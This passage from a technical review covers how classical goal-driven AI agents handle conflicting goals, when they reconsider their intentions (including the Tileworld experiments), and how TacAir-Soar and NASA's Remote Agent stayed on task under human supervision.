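| Rover, harmful effects only | about 75% | 100% | not reported |
| Rover, harmful and helpful effects | 54–67% | 100% | 34–47% fewer with reasoning |

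The agent without reasoning did much better in the second abstract test than in the first, although the researchers meant to keep the harmful interference the same. The size of the improvement from reasoning is therefore less certain than its direction. In the rover tests, the agent without reasoning did worse as the number of goals rose from 10 to 30. It also ran many plans for each success because it wasted effort on goals that failed.

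In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) added resources that an agent could use up, like energy. They gave an agent 30 goals that drew on five types of resource, and again ran each test 50 times. The agent without reasoning started all 30 goals at once and spread its resources over them. Unless resources were plentiful, it usually finished only a few. The reasoning agent started only the goals it had enough resources to complete, and finished every goal it started. When resources were low or medium, it achieved 36–96% more goals in about the same time.

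They then combined all three kinds of reasoning in a test with 20 goals. With a medium level of resources, the reasoning agent could not have pursued every goal separately, but it achieved them all by merging plans. Even with plentiful resources, the agent without reasoning failed at some goals and had resources left over, because its work on some goals had undone its work on others. The reasoning agent took less time overall because it ran fewer plans.

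These results show how much damage unmanaged interference can do, but the comparison agent was a weak baseline. It had no rules about order, and a careful programmer would probably write some. The researchers also designed the goals to interfere, and gave all the goals in a test the same tree structure. Shaw and colleagues built the Petri nets by hand, and the running times don't include that work.

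### Priorities in ICARUS

A simpler response is to rank the goals and work on the most important one. ICARUS does this, and Dongkyu Choi's *Reactive Goal Management in a Cognitive Architecture* (2011) describes an extension in which the ranking changes with the situation. Each stored goal has a priority and a relevance condition. When the condition matches the current situation, ICARUS activates the goal and adjusts its priority according to the strength of the match. It then works on the unmet goal with the highest adjusted priority.

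City driving, one of Choi's test domains, shows why this is useful. Suppose reaching the destination has a priority of 5 and always matches fully, so it scores 5. Avoiding a pedestrian has a priority of 10, which the agent multiplies by a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the pedestrian gets closer. The number might be 0.2 for a distant pedestrian, so avoidance scores 2 and the car drives on. When the number reaches 0.9, avoidance scores 9 and takes over. With a fixed ranking, the agent would either give way to every pedestrian in sight or put the destination first even when someone stepped into the road.

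Ranking goals by priority works when the agent needs to decide what to attend to now. It does not help when the solution depends on the order of steps within the goals. In the Sussman anomaly, ranking "A on B" first gives the five-action plan and ranking "B on C" first gives the six-action plan, since neither ranking leads the agent to clear A and then leave it where it is. Changing priorities can also cause the rover's back-and-forth trips, if each site becomes more urgent as soon as the rover leaves it. The agent may also never pursue a low-priority goal if a more important one is always unmet.

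Ranking goals can also make an agent miss chances to save effort by pursuing them together. In an example from John Horty and Martha Pollack that Shaw repeats, a person has an important goal of buying a shirt and a minor goal of buying a tie. The tie may not justify a separate trip, but buying it takes little extra effort while the person is already at the shops. An agent that considers only its top goal would not buy the tie.

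Other BDI researchers have used preferences to choose between incompatible goals. In *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002) rank sets of goals so that an agent can keep the best consistent set. They found that checking for consistency added no significant overhead. In some other systems, the programmer declares that one type of goal inhibits another. For example, a cleaning robot's goal of maintaining its battery might inhibit all its other goals, so that it never tries to clean a room while it needs to recharge. The robot can apply such a rule quickly because it does not have to examine its plans, but the rule will also block harmless activities.

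### Foreseeing conflicts or reacting to them

Looking ahead is most valuable when an agent cannot undo its mistakes. Suppose a robot in the Sussman problem has the two ordinary plans and protects each goal once achieved. If it happens to clear A first, it can still find the three-action solution. If it puts B on C first, protection prevents it from taking the pile apart, so it can never reach A. Protection detects the conflict only after the wrong move. INTERPLAN made the same mistake while planning, so it could discard the attempt. To recover, a robot would have to take the blocks apart, and a rover would already have used the energy.

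But planning everything in advance can take a great deal of computation. The goal-plan tree problem is to decide whether an agent can choose plans and order their steps so that it achieves all its goals without running out of resources. Shaw and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their test problems were easy enough to solve in practice, so they suggested that some types of tree may be much easier than the general problem.

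Summaries reduce the work because an agent can often rule out a conflict near the top of the tree without examining every step below. Otherwise it has to look further down, and the amount of summary information can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Shaw describes a test in which Clement and Durfee compared planning with and without summaries. Without summaries, planning time rose steeply over the first five problems, and then the program ran out of memory. With summaries, planning time rose slowly and the program solved more problems before it also ran out of memory.

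Foresight also depends on accurate descriptions of what the plans do. If the programmer forgets to record that analysing soil drains the battery, the summary will be wrong however carefully the agent reasons with it. An agent can also be too cautious. Shaw points out that almost any action could conflict with something, so an agent that refused every goal with a possible conflict would adopt few or none.

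The more successful systems divided the work of handling conflicts. Thangarajah and colleagues' system built the trees and summaries before the agent ran, and the agent then watched only for the conflicts these had identified. INTERPLAN treated its goals as independent until it found evidence that they were not. It is sensible for an agent that acts in the world to check in advance for conflicts that would use up a resource or destroy something it cannot restore, and to handle the others as they arise. For example, a rover that uses up its energy driving between two sites loses both samples, whereas a late reply to a radio message may cause only a few seconds' delay.

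## When should an agent drop a goal?

An agent may have to give up a goal because it conflicts with another, has become impossible, or is no longer wanted by anyone. Soar's automatic removal of stale subgoals does not help with top-level goals, or with a goal that is still achievable but no longer the best use of the agent's time. To recognize such a goal, the agent has to stop and think, and it makes no progress in the meantime. Researchers who built BDI agents studied this trade-off most closely. They use the term "reconsideration" for checking whether to keep a goal or plan.

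### Why settle on an intention at all?

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that real agents lack the computing power to work out the best action afresh at every moment. Deliberation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in a way that makes the conclusion wrong.

Their solution is to let earlier decisions limit later ones. Suppose somebody has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon. She can concentrate on how to get there, ignore invitations that clash with it, and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She loses these benefits if she keeps asking herself whether to go, so an intention has to resist reconsideration to be useful. But she can't foresee everything, so she must sometimes be willing to change her mind.

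Bratman and colleagues gave these two needs separate mechanisms. A compatibility filter discards any new option that clashes with the agent's plans. A filter override, which runs alongside it, lets a clashing option through if it meets conditions the designer set in advance. The agent then deliberates between the new option and its existing plan, and may still keep the plan. Both mechanisms must take much less computation than deliberation, or they would have no advantage over deliberating every time.

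In their terms, an agent is cautious when it reconsiders its plan because another option conflicts with it, and bold when it does not. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary robot, Rosie, that has to repair a computer display. Rosie expects the picture tube to be burnt out, so it brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result | Was that the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|---|
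| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Yes | It turns the contrast up, which is much cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but the comparison took longer than it was worth | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Yes | It replaces the tube as planned | No |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | No | It loses nothing | Yes |
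| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | It misses a cheap improvement | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | No | It gets on with its other jobs | Yes |

No override can get all six cases right. To know whether deliberation would be worthwhile, Rosie would have to know the outcome of deliberating, and then it would not need to deliberate. If the designer makes Rosie more cautious to avoid the fifth case, the second and third will happen more often. The best balance depends on the job. When tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up, but it need not do so when the tubes are nearly interchangeable.

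Judging a policy by its results over many cases therefore makes more sense than judging each decision separately. Bratman later conjectured that this approach might suit the design of an AI planner, but he preferred a more restricted theory for people.

### Persistent goals and three kinds of commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes it is not true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. They called this fanatical commitment. In a weaker, relativized form, the agent can also drop the goal when some other stated condition holds. For example, it might drop the goal of fetching an umbrella if it comes to believe the rain has stopped.

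In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) distinguished three strategies for deciding when to drop a goal. In the table, φ is what the agent intends to bring about.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Release condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved φ | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
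| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved φ, or φ is no longer one of its goals | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

BEL and GOAL refer to the agent's beliefs and goals, ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The expression "optional ◇φ" means that φ eventually becomes true in at least one of the futures open to the agent.

Suppose an office robot intends to bring Ana a cup of coffee, and the coffee machine breaks. A blindly committed robot keeps pressing the button because it still has no coffee to deliver. A single-minded robot gives up when it realises it can't get coffee. But if the machine works and Ana has gone home, the single-minded robot takes the coffee to an empty room, because delivering it is still possible.

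An open-minded robot can drop the delivery when Ana leaves, as long as her departure removes the goal. But it keeps working on a delivery only while it still has that goal. If it treats the newest request as its only goal, it drops each delivery when the next request arrives, and it won't deliver any coffee if new requests keep arriving before it can finish.

Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A robot using this strategy would stop if Ana no longer wanted coffee, but it would not keep reconsidering which machine to use.

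All three strategies depend on what the agent believes, so a robot that wrongly believes it has delivered the coffee will stop under any of them. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, but their proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever. Since a blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, this assumption guarantees that belief even when the task is impossible. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they acknowledge that real agents often can't meet this condition.

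The definitions also don't specify how often the agent should look for evidence that its goal has lapsed. A single-minded robot that checks the coffee machine every second has the same kind of commitment as one that checks it every hour, but the two will behave very differently.

### The cost of checking

A calculation shows how much the frequency of checking can matter. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each taking one time unit, and the goal has a 5% chance of vanishing in each unit. Whenever the agent finishes or drops a plan, it can immediately start on another goal of the same kind.

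An agent that never checks spends ten time units on every goal. The probability that the goal is still there at the end is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, so the agent achieves 0.599 / 10 ≈ 0.060 goals per time unit.

Now suppose the agent checks after every step and checking takes no time. Each goal is as likely to survive as before, but the agent stops working on a goal as soon as it vanishes. It always takes the first step, takes the second with a probability of 0.95, the third with a probability of 0.95², and so on. Its average time per goal is

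1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 8.03

so it achieves 0.599 / 8.03 ≈ 0.075 goals per time unit, about 25% more than the agent that never checks.

If each check takes one time unit, a step and its check take two. The goal now has to last for 20 time units, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358. It survives each step and check with a probability of 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average time per goal is

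2 × (1 − 0.9025¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 13.16

and the agent achieves 0.358 / 13.16 ≈ 0.027 goals per time unit. This is less than half of what it would achieve by never checking. Most of the loss comes from delay, because the extra ten time units give the goal more time to vanish.

The agent could also check only once, after the fifth step. It then always spends six time units and, with a probability of 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, another five, for an average of 9.68. The goal survives all 11 time units with a probability of 0.569, which gives 0.059 goals per time unit. At a 5% risk, even one check is not quite worth the time it takes, but the same calculations show that it is at a 20% risk.

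| Policy | Goals per time unit, 5% risk | Goals per time unit, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.060 | 0.0107 |
| Check after every step, at no cost | 0.075 | 0.0241 |
| Check once halfway, at a cost of one time unit | 0.059 | 0.0117 |
| Check after every step, at a cost of one time unit each | 0.027 | 0.0021 |

Faster change makes checking once worthwhile, but checking after every step is still the worst policy in the table. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a better goal may have appeared, which is another reason to check.

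### The Tileworld experiments

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulation for testing these policies. An agent moves around a square grid and pushes tiles into holes to score points, while obstacles block some cells. Holes appear and disappear as the agent works. Cariani (2024) explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the grid is a simplified version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

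Pollack and Ringuette built their agent to the design of Bratman and colleagues. Its filter override let it reconsider only if a new hole was worth more than its current target by a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, an agent on its way to a 50-point hole would ignore a new 60-point hole but consider an 80-point one. Researchers could make the agent bolder by raising the margin.

This first version was a weak test of whether filtering saves time, because the agent had little to think about. All its goals were of the same type, and it earned the same score however it filled a hole. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later gave this as a reason for adding more complicated choices.

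In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a schedule. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its plan, and a third agent reconsidered at a fixed interval in between. They varied how quickly the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to make a plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total value of the holes available.

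The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it did not waste time reconsidering, while the cautious agent did better when the world changed very quickly.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, found a similar reversal on a grid 20 cells wide, with 25 runs of 15,000 time steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, after which the cautious agent did better. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it made a new plan after every move.

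The bold agent's early lead is odd, since the calculation above suggests that checking should help at any rate of change if it takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge say it is natural to stick to a plan when little is likely to change, but this does not explain why checking more often would do harm. A check can help only if the agent makes good use of what it learns. Their agents always chose the nearest hole and ignored where the other holes were, so some changes of target may have been mistakes.

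### An experiment in which commitment never did worse

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The agent now had to refuel. It could build stockpiles of tiles as well as fill holes, and it earned more points if a tile's shape matched the hole. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

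The most committed agent was more effective on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at every rate from 3 to 50, but not at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60. Results varied widely in the slowest world because the agent sometimes had time to complete every task. Both agents did very badly in the fastest world.

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, peaked and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has few new options to filter out and usually has time to consider them anyway. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by taking time to think, so filtering helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so filtering out a good opportunity does more harm.

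These results do not fit a simple rule that bold agents do better in slow worlds and cautious agents do better in fast ones. One likely reason is that Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent never reconsidered until it had finished its plan, whereas Pollack's filter could let an important option through. The richer world also gave the agent more to think about each time it stopped. And Pollack may not have tested a world in which missed opportunities hurt performance more than the deliberation needed to catch them.

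### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

In all of these experiments, the designer fixed the policy before the agent started. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could adjust its commitment as circumstances changed. They treated deliberation as an action and had the agent compare the estimated value of deliberating with that of taking the next step in its plan. They adapted this approach from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald.

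In Tileworld, the agent decides whether to deliberate again by dividing its average distance to all the cells on the grid by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If its target is closer than the result, it carries on. Otherwise, it deliberates, because the more holes have appeared, the more likely it is that one of them is closer than the target. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the target is 4 steps away. With two new holes, the result is 10 / 2 = 5, so the agent carries on. With three, the result is about 3.3, so the agent deliberates.

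When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent disappeared. Schut and Wooldridge still judged it better, because it achieved a similar score while moving much less.

The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer, the opposite of what the calculation above recommends. Schut and Wooldridge point out that more can change while a slow planner is working, so it may need to replan sooner. But their test ignores planning time, so slower planning gives the agent no reason to plan less often. This may be partly why the agent lost its lead.

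Cariani objects that the test leaves out other things that affect the value of deliberation, such as the scores of the new holes and how close they are. The agent also relied on its designers to tell it how often holes appear and disappear, which Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge as a limitation.

Cariani argues that Pollack and Ringuette's comparison of scores is also too narrow. Suppose an agent has 90 points, needs 100 as soon as possible, and is on its way to a distant 50-point hole. If a 10-point hole opens beside it, the agent should fill that one, but a filter that compares only scores will discard it. A filter could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall, but that would save almost no deliberation, because the agent has to deliberate to work out which option is more desirable.

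Cariani instead proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on some measure the agent can judge with almost no effort. The agent in this example already knows how far away each hole is, so it could reconsider when the new hole is close. It would still need to deliberate before deciding whether to switch targets.

### What a toy world can establish

The experiments support the claim that neither persistence nor readiness to reconsider is best everywhere. In the same Tileworld, with the same planning time, the bold agent did better at some rates of change and the cautious agent did better at others. A simulated counterexample like this is enough to refute a universal rule. Pollack's results do not contradict this finding, but they show that in some worlds strong commitment may be at least as good as caution at every rate of change tried so far.

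A toy world is much less useful for deciding how often a particular agent should reconsider. The crossover at 28 depends on how long the holes last, how large the grid is and how the agent chooses its targets. Pollack defends deliberately giving up realism for control, at least in the short run, because researchers can then change one feature at a time.

Some of the simplifications in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments favour cautious agents. An agent could see the whole grid without error, whereas a robot may have to travel to find out whether its goal still makes sense. Abandoning a hole also left nothing to clean up, but a robot that stops a job halfway may leave a machine in pieces.

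In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues took a step towards real robots by combining BDI deliberation with a navigation system for mobile robots. They illustrate the combination with Milou, a robot that fetches food in a factory. The example helps show how the two parts can work together, but it can't establish which policy is best.

Persisting for too long can also be more dangerous than it is in Tileworld, where an agent that heads for a vanished hole loses only time. In the ten-step example, the goal has about a 37% chance of vanishing before the last step. If taking that step for a vanished goal did damage that took ten time units to repair, an agent that never checked would spend an average of 3.7 time units per plan on repairs. A one-unit check just before the last step would then be worthwhile, but checking after every step would not.

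## What kept these agents on task in long operations?

Unlike the agents in Tileworld or the blocks world, two goal-driven systems in the late 1990s had jobs that people depended on them to finish. TacAir-Soar, the air-combat program discussed earlier, flew simulated aircraft in a large military exercise in 1997. Remote Agent, a NASA program, controlled a space probe in May 1999. Neither deployment had a comparison group, so the evidence about what kept the agents on task comes from their designs and from the occasions when something went wrong.

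### TacAir-Soar in a 48-hour exercise

TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW-97), a training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999). *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* reports that the program could carry out most of the missions the US military flies in such aircraft, and that its novelty lay mainly in its scale and integration. Each agent had to stay on task only for its own mission, such as flying a patrol or supporting another aircraft as its wingman, rather than for the whole exercise.

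Wray and Laird describe how such a mission breaks down into subgoals. When enemy aircraft enter the patrol area, the lead agent decides to intercept them. It chooses a form of attack, which requires getting close enough to fire, so it turns to a particular heading. The stack is now five levels deep. The patrol at the top comes from the agent's orders, and programmers had written the subtasks below it.

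The rules of engagement limit the agent's choices further. If they forbid deadly force, the agent tries to scare the enemy away, however many aircraft each side has. The rules work much like Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter, except that a commander sets them.

TacAir-Soar could also accept new orders in flight. This mattered because Soar does not automatically remove a top-level goal when the reasons for it no longer hold. A person who knew that a mission had become pointless could give the agent a new one.

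Soar's built-in checks probably contributed less than they would in a later agent. In 1997 TacAir-Soar still ran on the old architecture, with its partial check on subgoals and incomplete hand-written rules. It could fly the exercise anyway, but we can't infer from that how often an agent acted on an outdated conclusion.

### How Remote Agent turned goals into commands

Remote Agent's subgoals came from a model of the spacecraft and from procedures, both written by people in advance. It was not impasse-driven and had nothing like Soar's substates, so a gap in its knowledge did not automatically become a new goal.

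NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the program and tested it on Deep Space 1, a probe NASA launched in October 1998 to try out 12 new technologies. Ground staff normally control a probe by sending it detailed sequences of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues) reports that the mission profile for this test contained only two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

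A planner turned these goals into a schedule. In its model, determining the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to photograph. The camera had to point at each asteroid, so the planner added a turn if the probe was facing another way. Under the model, the probe also could not take pictures while the engine was thrusting, or turn during a communication session with Earth. Thrusting required 2,416 watts of power, a constant heading, and engine standby immediately before and after.

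The planner resolved many conflicts between goals before the probe acted, and it could reject low-priority goals that did not fit in the plan. A typical plan had 15 to 25 activities and 90 to 134 constraints, and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

The executive, a separate component, broke each activity into commands. It treated a goal as a state to maintain for a set period. If a device had to stay on from 2:00 to 3:00 and went off at 2:30, the executive would try to turn it back on.

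Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how the executive kept tasks from undoing each other's work. Before a task could turn the camera on, it had to lock the condition "camera on", which prevented other tasks from turning it off. A monitoring process compared the locked conditions with a database of current conditions and interrupted any task whose conditions no longer held. Soar's goal dependency set serves a similar purpose, but Soar works out the relevant facts itself, whereas Remote Agent's tasks had to lock the conditions they needed.

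The third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. After each command, it compared the sensor readings with what its model predicted. If the two differed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain the readings. It could also suggest the repair that required the least effort.

If the camera fails to turn on, the executive requests a repair from Livingstone, such as resending the command or resetting a device, and the original task stays active as long as it has time to spare. If every repair fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the probe into a safe standby state and requests a new plan that allows for the broken camera. If a problem is too serious even for that, the software "gives up and waits for help from Earth", according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

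This order was a practical way to decide when to reconsider a plan. A new plan could take more than an hour to generate, so replanning after every minor fault would have left the probe idle much of the time. But a local repair could disrupt another goal. The mechanisms that steered the engine and the solar panels shared a circuit board, so resetting the board to fix one meant temporarily losing control of the other. The executive therefore had to account for the rest of the schedule when it made a repair.

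### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control of the probe at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. It made a plan, made a new one in response to a simulated fault in the camera's power switch, photographed the asteroids and started the engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, some 20 hours after Remote Agent took control, ground staff noticed that it had not turned the engine off as expected.

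Two processes in the executive had each stopped to wait for the other. They worked in turn, and each signalled an event to wake the other. A counter recorded the events, so that a process could check whether it had missed one before it went to sleep. Havelund and colleagues traced the deadlock to a gap between this check and the wait:

1. The first process checks the counter, finds no new event and decides to wait.
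2. Before it starts waiting, the second process signals an event. The counter goes up, but the first process has already checked it.
3. The first process goes to sleep, waiting for an event that has already happened.
4. The second process waits for a signal that the first will send only after it wakes.

The programmers could have prevented this by making the check and the wait a critical section, a piece of code that other processes cannot interrupt. The error required such precise timing that it had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

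Havelund's group had found the same kind of error in 1997, in the process that monitored the executive's locks. That process could go to sleep just as a locked condition failed, so tasks would keep relying on a condition that no longer held. The group found the error with a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code. Preparing that version took about 12 person-weeks. The code that failed in flight was written later, and nobody checked it this way before launch. After the failure, the group obtained the source code without being told where the error was, and found the error over a weekend.

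The deadlock was a programming error unrelated to the agent's goals or plan. It still left the agent unable to finish its task, and none of the automatic safeguards ended the run. The executive normally put the probe into a safe state when a task missed a hard deadline, but the part of the executive that carried out the plan had stopped.

The probe was in no danger. Rayman writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the operations team avoided any action that might make the problem harder to diagnose, and first sent commands to inspect the agent's state. The executive could still respond to these commands. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that a command from the ground halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m. By then Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives.

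The team found the cause that afternoon and wrote a correction. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that the project's managers accepted the new run but not the correction, because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

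In the second run, on Friday, a message about the state of the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the agent's record of the engine no longer matched its actual state. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the readings periodically would have corrected the record, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment. The mismatch turned out to be harmless, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

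### What people supplied

Both systems relied on a combination of knowledge, limits and supervision.

| Source of control | TacAir-Soar | Remote Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written task knowledge | More than 450 subtasks | Models of the spacecraft and procedures for operating it |
| Orders and rules | Mission orders and rules of engagement | Two goals and a set of flight rules |
| Available actions | Flying and fighting with a simulated aircraft | Commands that the existing flight software accepted |
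| Architectural checks | Removal of some outdated subgoals | Locks, fault diagnosis and replanning |
| People | New orders during flight | New goals, direct commands and an off switch |

Without the hand-written knowledge, neither system would have had anything to do, but that knowledge was expensive. Remote Agent cost $8 million to develop between 1995 and 1999, including an early prototype. Bernard and colleagues describe writing its goals in the required form as a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could do. Testing produced 233 problem reports about the planner. About 45% concerned its model of the spacecraft, and fewer than 10% the general-purpose planning program.

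People also made the task easier when the planner could not handle it. Late in testing, the planner often ran out of time because it kept revisiting earlier choices, a form of the runaway search that Soar's builders had encountered. The team had designed the tests for turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. Mission managers had also asked for changes that led the team to replace a six-day scenario with a two-day one, with less spare time between activities.

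It was too late to test every variation, so the team designed the two-day scenario to avoid the combinations that caused trouble. They then tested 88 possible starting times for a new plan, chosen around the 25 moments when the plan's structure would change. The planner would still have failed at about 0.5% of all starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in two days, and the team wrote a procedure for that case too.

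The managers were also worried about the thermal effects of switching the camera off. The team had already planned to simulate a switch stuck in the on position, so they left this simulated fault in place for the whole two-day run. Remote Agent kept the camera on because false sensor readings led it to conclude that the camera could not be turned off. This was a quick way to enforce a new restriction, but it worked only because the people supervising the agent controlled what it observed.

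A single command, from the ground or from the probe's fault protection, could shut Remote Agent down completely. Nayak and colleagues say this kind of control was important in convincing the project that ground staff could easily take the spacecraft back. The team set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly before the fault protection did. If Remote Agent did not fix a fault quickly enough, the fault protection would shut it down and take over.

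This arrangement covered faults in the spacecraft, but during the deadlock the spacecraft was healthy. People noticed the problem because an expected command never came. The ground team had a file of predicted events for scheduling specialists. A program on the probe could have similarly compared events with predictions and raised an alarm when the engine stayed on too long. Such a check has to run separately from the agent, or the same failure may stop both.

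### How much autonomy did the agents show?

The deployments showed that agents could pursue a goal for hours through many subgoals, in changing conditions, without a person choosing each step. Remote Agent's planner also solved a problem its team had not tested. During the first run, it went back over its choices much more than in a ground test the day before, which worried the team. They later found that the probe had a different file of asteroid targets than the one used in the test.

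The evidence about reliability is much weaker. Remote Agent met all of its objectives, but these were to demonstrate capabilities, such as planning on board or replanning after a failure, and meeting them once does not show how often the agent would succeed. It diagnosed and repaired only simulated faults that the team had chosen. One of the two unplanned software problems stopped it, and the other left it with a false record that happened to do no harm. It needed rescuing once in about 26 hours of working time, too short a period to estimate a failure rate.

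TacAir-Soar is better evidence that the approach could work on a large scale, since it flew many kinds of missions and many aircraft. But it flew in a simulation, where crashes do no real damage, and its programmers had written subtasks for those missions. Its success gives little evidence of how an agent would behave in a situation its programmers had not considered.

Both agents had considerable freedom in how they carried out a task but very little say in what the task was. Remote Agent could decide when to turn the probe and which repair to try, but could not decide that a different asteroid mission would be more worthwhile. A TacAir-Soar pilot could choose between two forms of attack, but only after a commander had permitted deadly force. Because of these limits, the agents were easier to keep on task, but neither deployment tested whether an agent with broader goals and more freedom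 would stay on task as long.

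## Did these agents ever form goals nobody gave them?

TacAir-Soar and Remote Agent set many subgoals that nobody had individually requested, but people chose the missions those subgoals served. Other researchers built agents that adopted new top-level goals when something unexpected happened, though a designer had usually written those goals in advance and described the situations that called for them.

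An agent can get a goal in three ways. A designer or user can supply it as a top-level goal. The agent can create it as a subgoal, as Soar does at an impasse. Or the agent can formulate a new top-level goal in response to a surprise. For example, a survey vessel that detects an enemy might form the goal of retreating. This is a top-level goal rather than a subgoal of the survey because retreating conflicts with the survey and does nothing to complete it.

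### What makes a goal the agent's own?

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, ask why a dog seems autonomous and a chess computer does not, even though the computer is better at a difficult task. They attribute the difference to the kinds of goals each has. Covrigaru belonged to the Soar group, and Soar is one of the paper's examples.

They first reject gaining new goals as a test of autonomy. A program can gain a new goal only by accepting one from outside or by constructing a subgoal, so its initial structure determines, directly or indirectly, every goal it will ever have. New goals are also too easy to produce. Unix gains one whenever a user starts a process, and a program could generate goals at random, but few people would call either autonomous.

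One test of autonomy is whether a system can choose among several independent top-level goals. By this test, someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous choice, even though they invented neither option. Soar's automatic subgoaling fails the test because each subgoal depends on the goal above it. A chess program also fails because it has only one top-level goal.

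Covrigaru and Lindsay also expect an autonomous system to have some goals that are never finished, which they call homeostatic, and argue that it needs them to keep going over time. A child asked to wash the dishes in the sink is done when the sink is empty, but a maid who must always keep clean dishes in the cabinet has to start again whenever they run out.

Their point about novelty applies to any deterministic system, including people, whom they assume to be deterministic. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish an agent that follows a rule such as "retreat if you hear sonar" from one that has only a general aim of staying safe and works out that it should retreat. A more useful question is how specifically someone anticipated the goal.

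*Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgason, 2012) sets a stricter standard, requiring an autonomous system to cope with unforeseen changes in its tasks and surroundings and to improve through learning. Thórisson and Helgason imagine an exploration robot that could work on Mars, in the Sahara or in the Amazon jungle without its makers knowing in advance where it would go. They reviewed nine systems, including Soar and ACT-R, for their ability to act in real time, manage limited resources, learn, and improve their own methods of learning. All nine lacked some of the features the robot would need. Thórisson and Helgason could not rank the systems by experiment because each had worked on different tasks and no suitable common test existed.

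Even their imaginary robot gets its top-level goals, exploring and surviving, from its makers. It has to work out what these goals require in each place.

### Goal-driven autonomy, step by step

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced a method for agents that change their goals when events surprise them. The agent begins with a goal that somebody has given it. Its planner produces a sequence of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a matching sequence of expectations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, which describe what should be true after each action. While it carries out the plan, the agent repeats four steps:

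1. It compares the situation after action *a*ᵢ with expectation *x*ᵢ. Any mismatch is a discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation, usually a hidden event or object that would account for the discrepancy.
3. It uses the discrepancy, the explanation and the current situation to formulate a goal, if they call for one.
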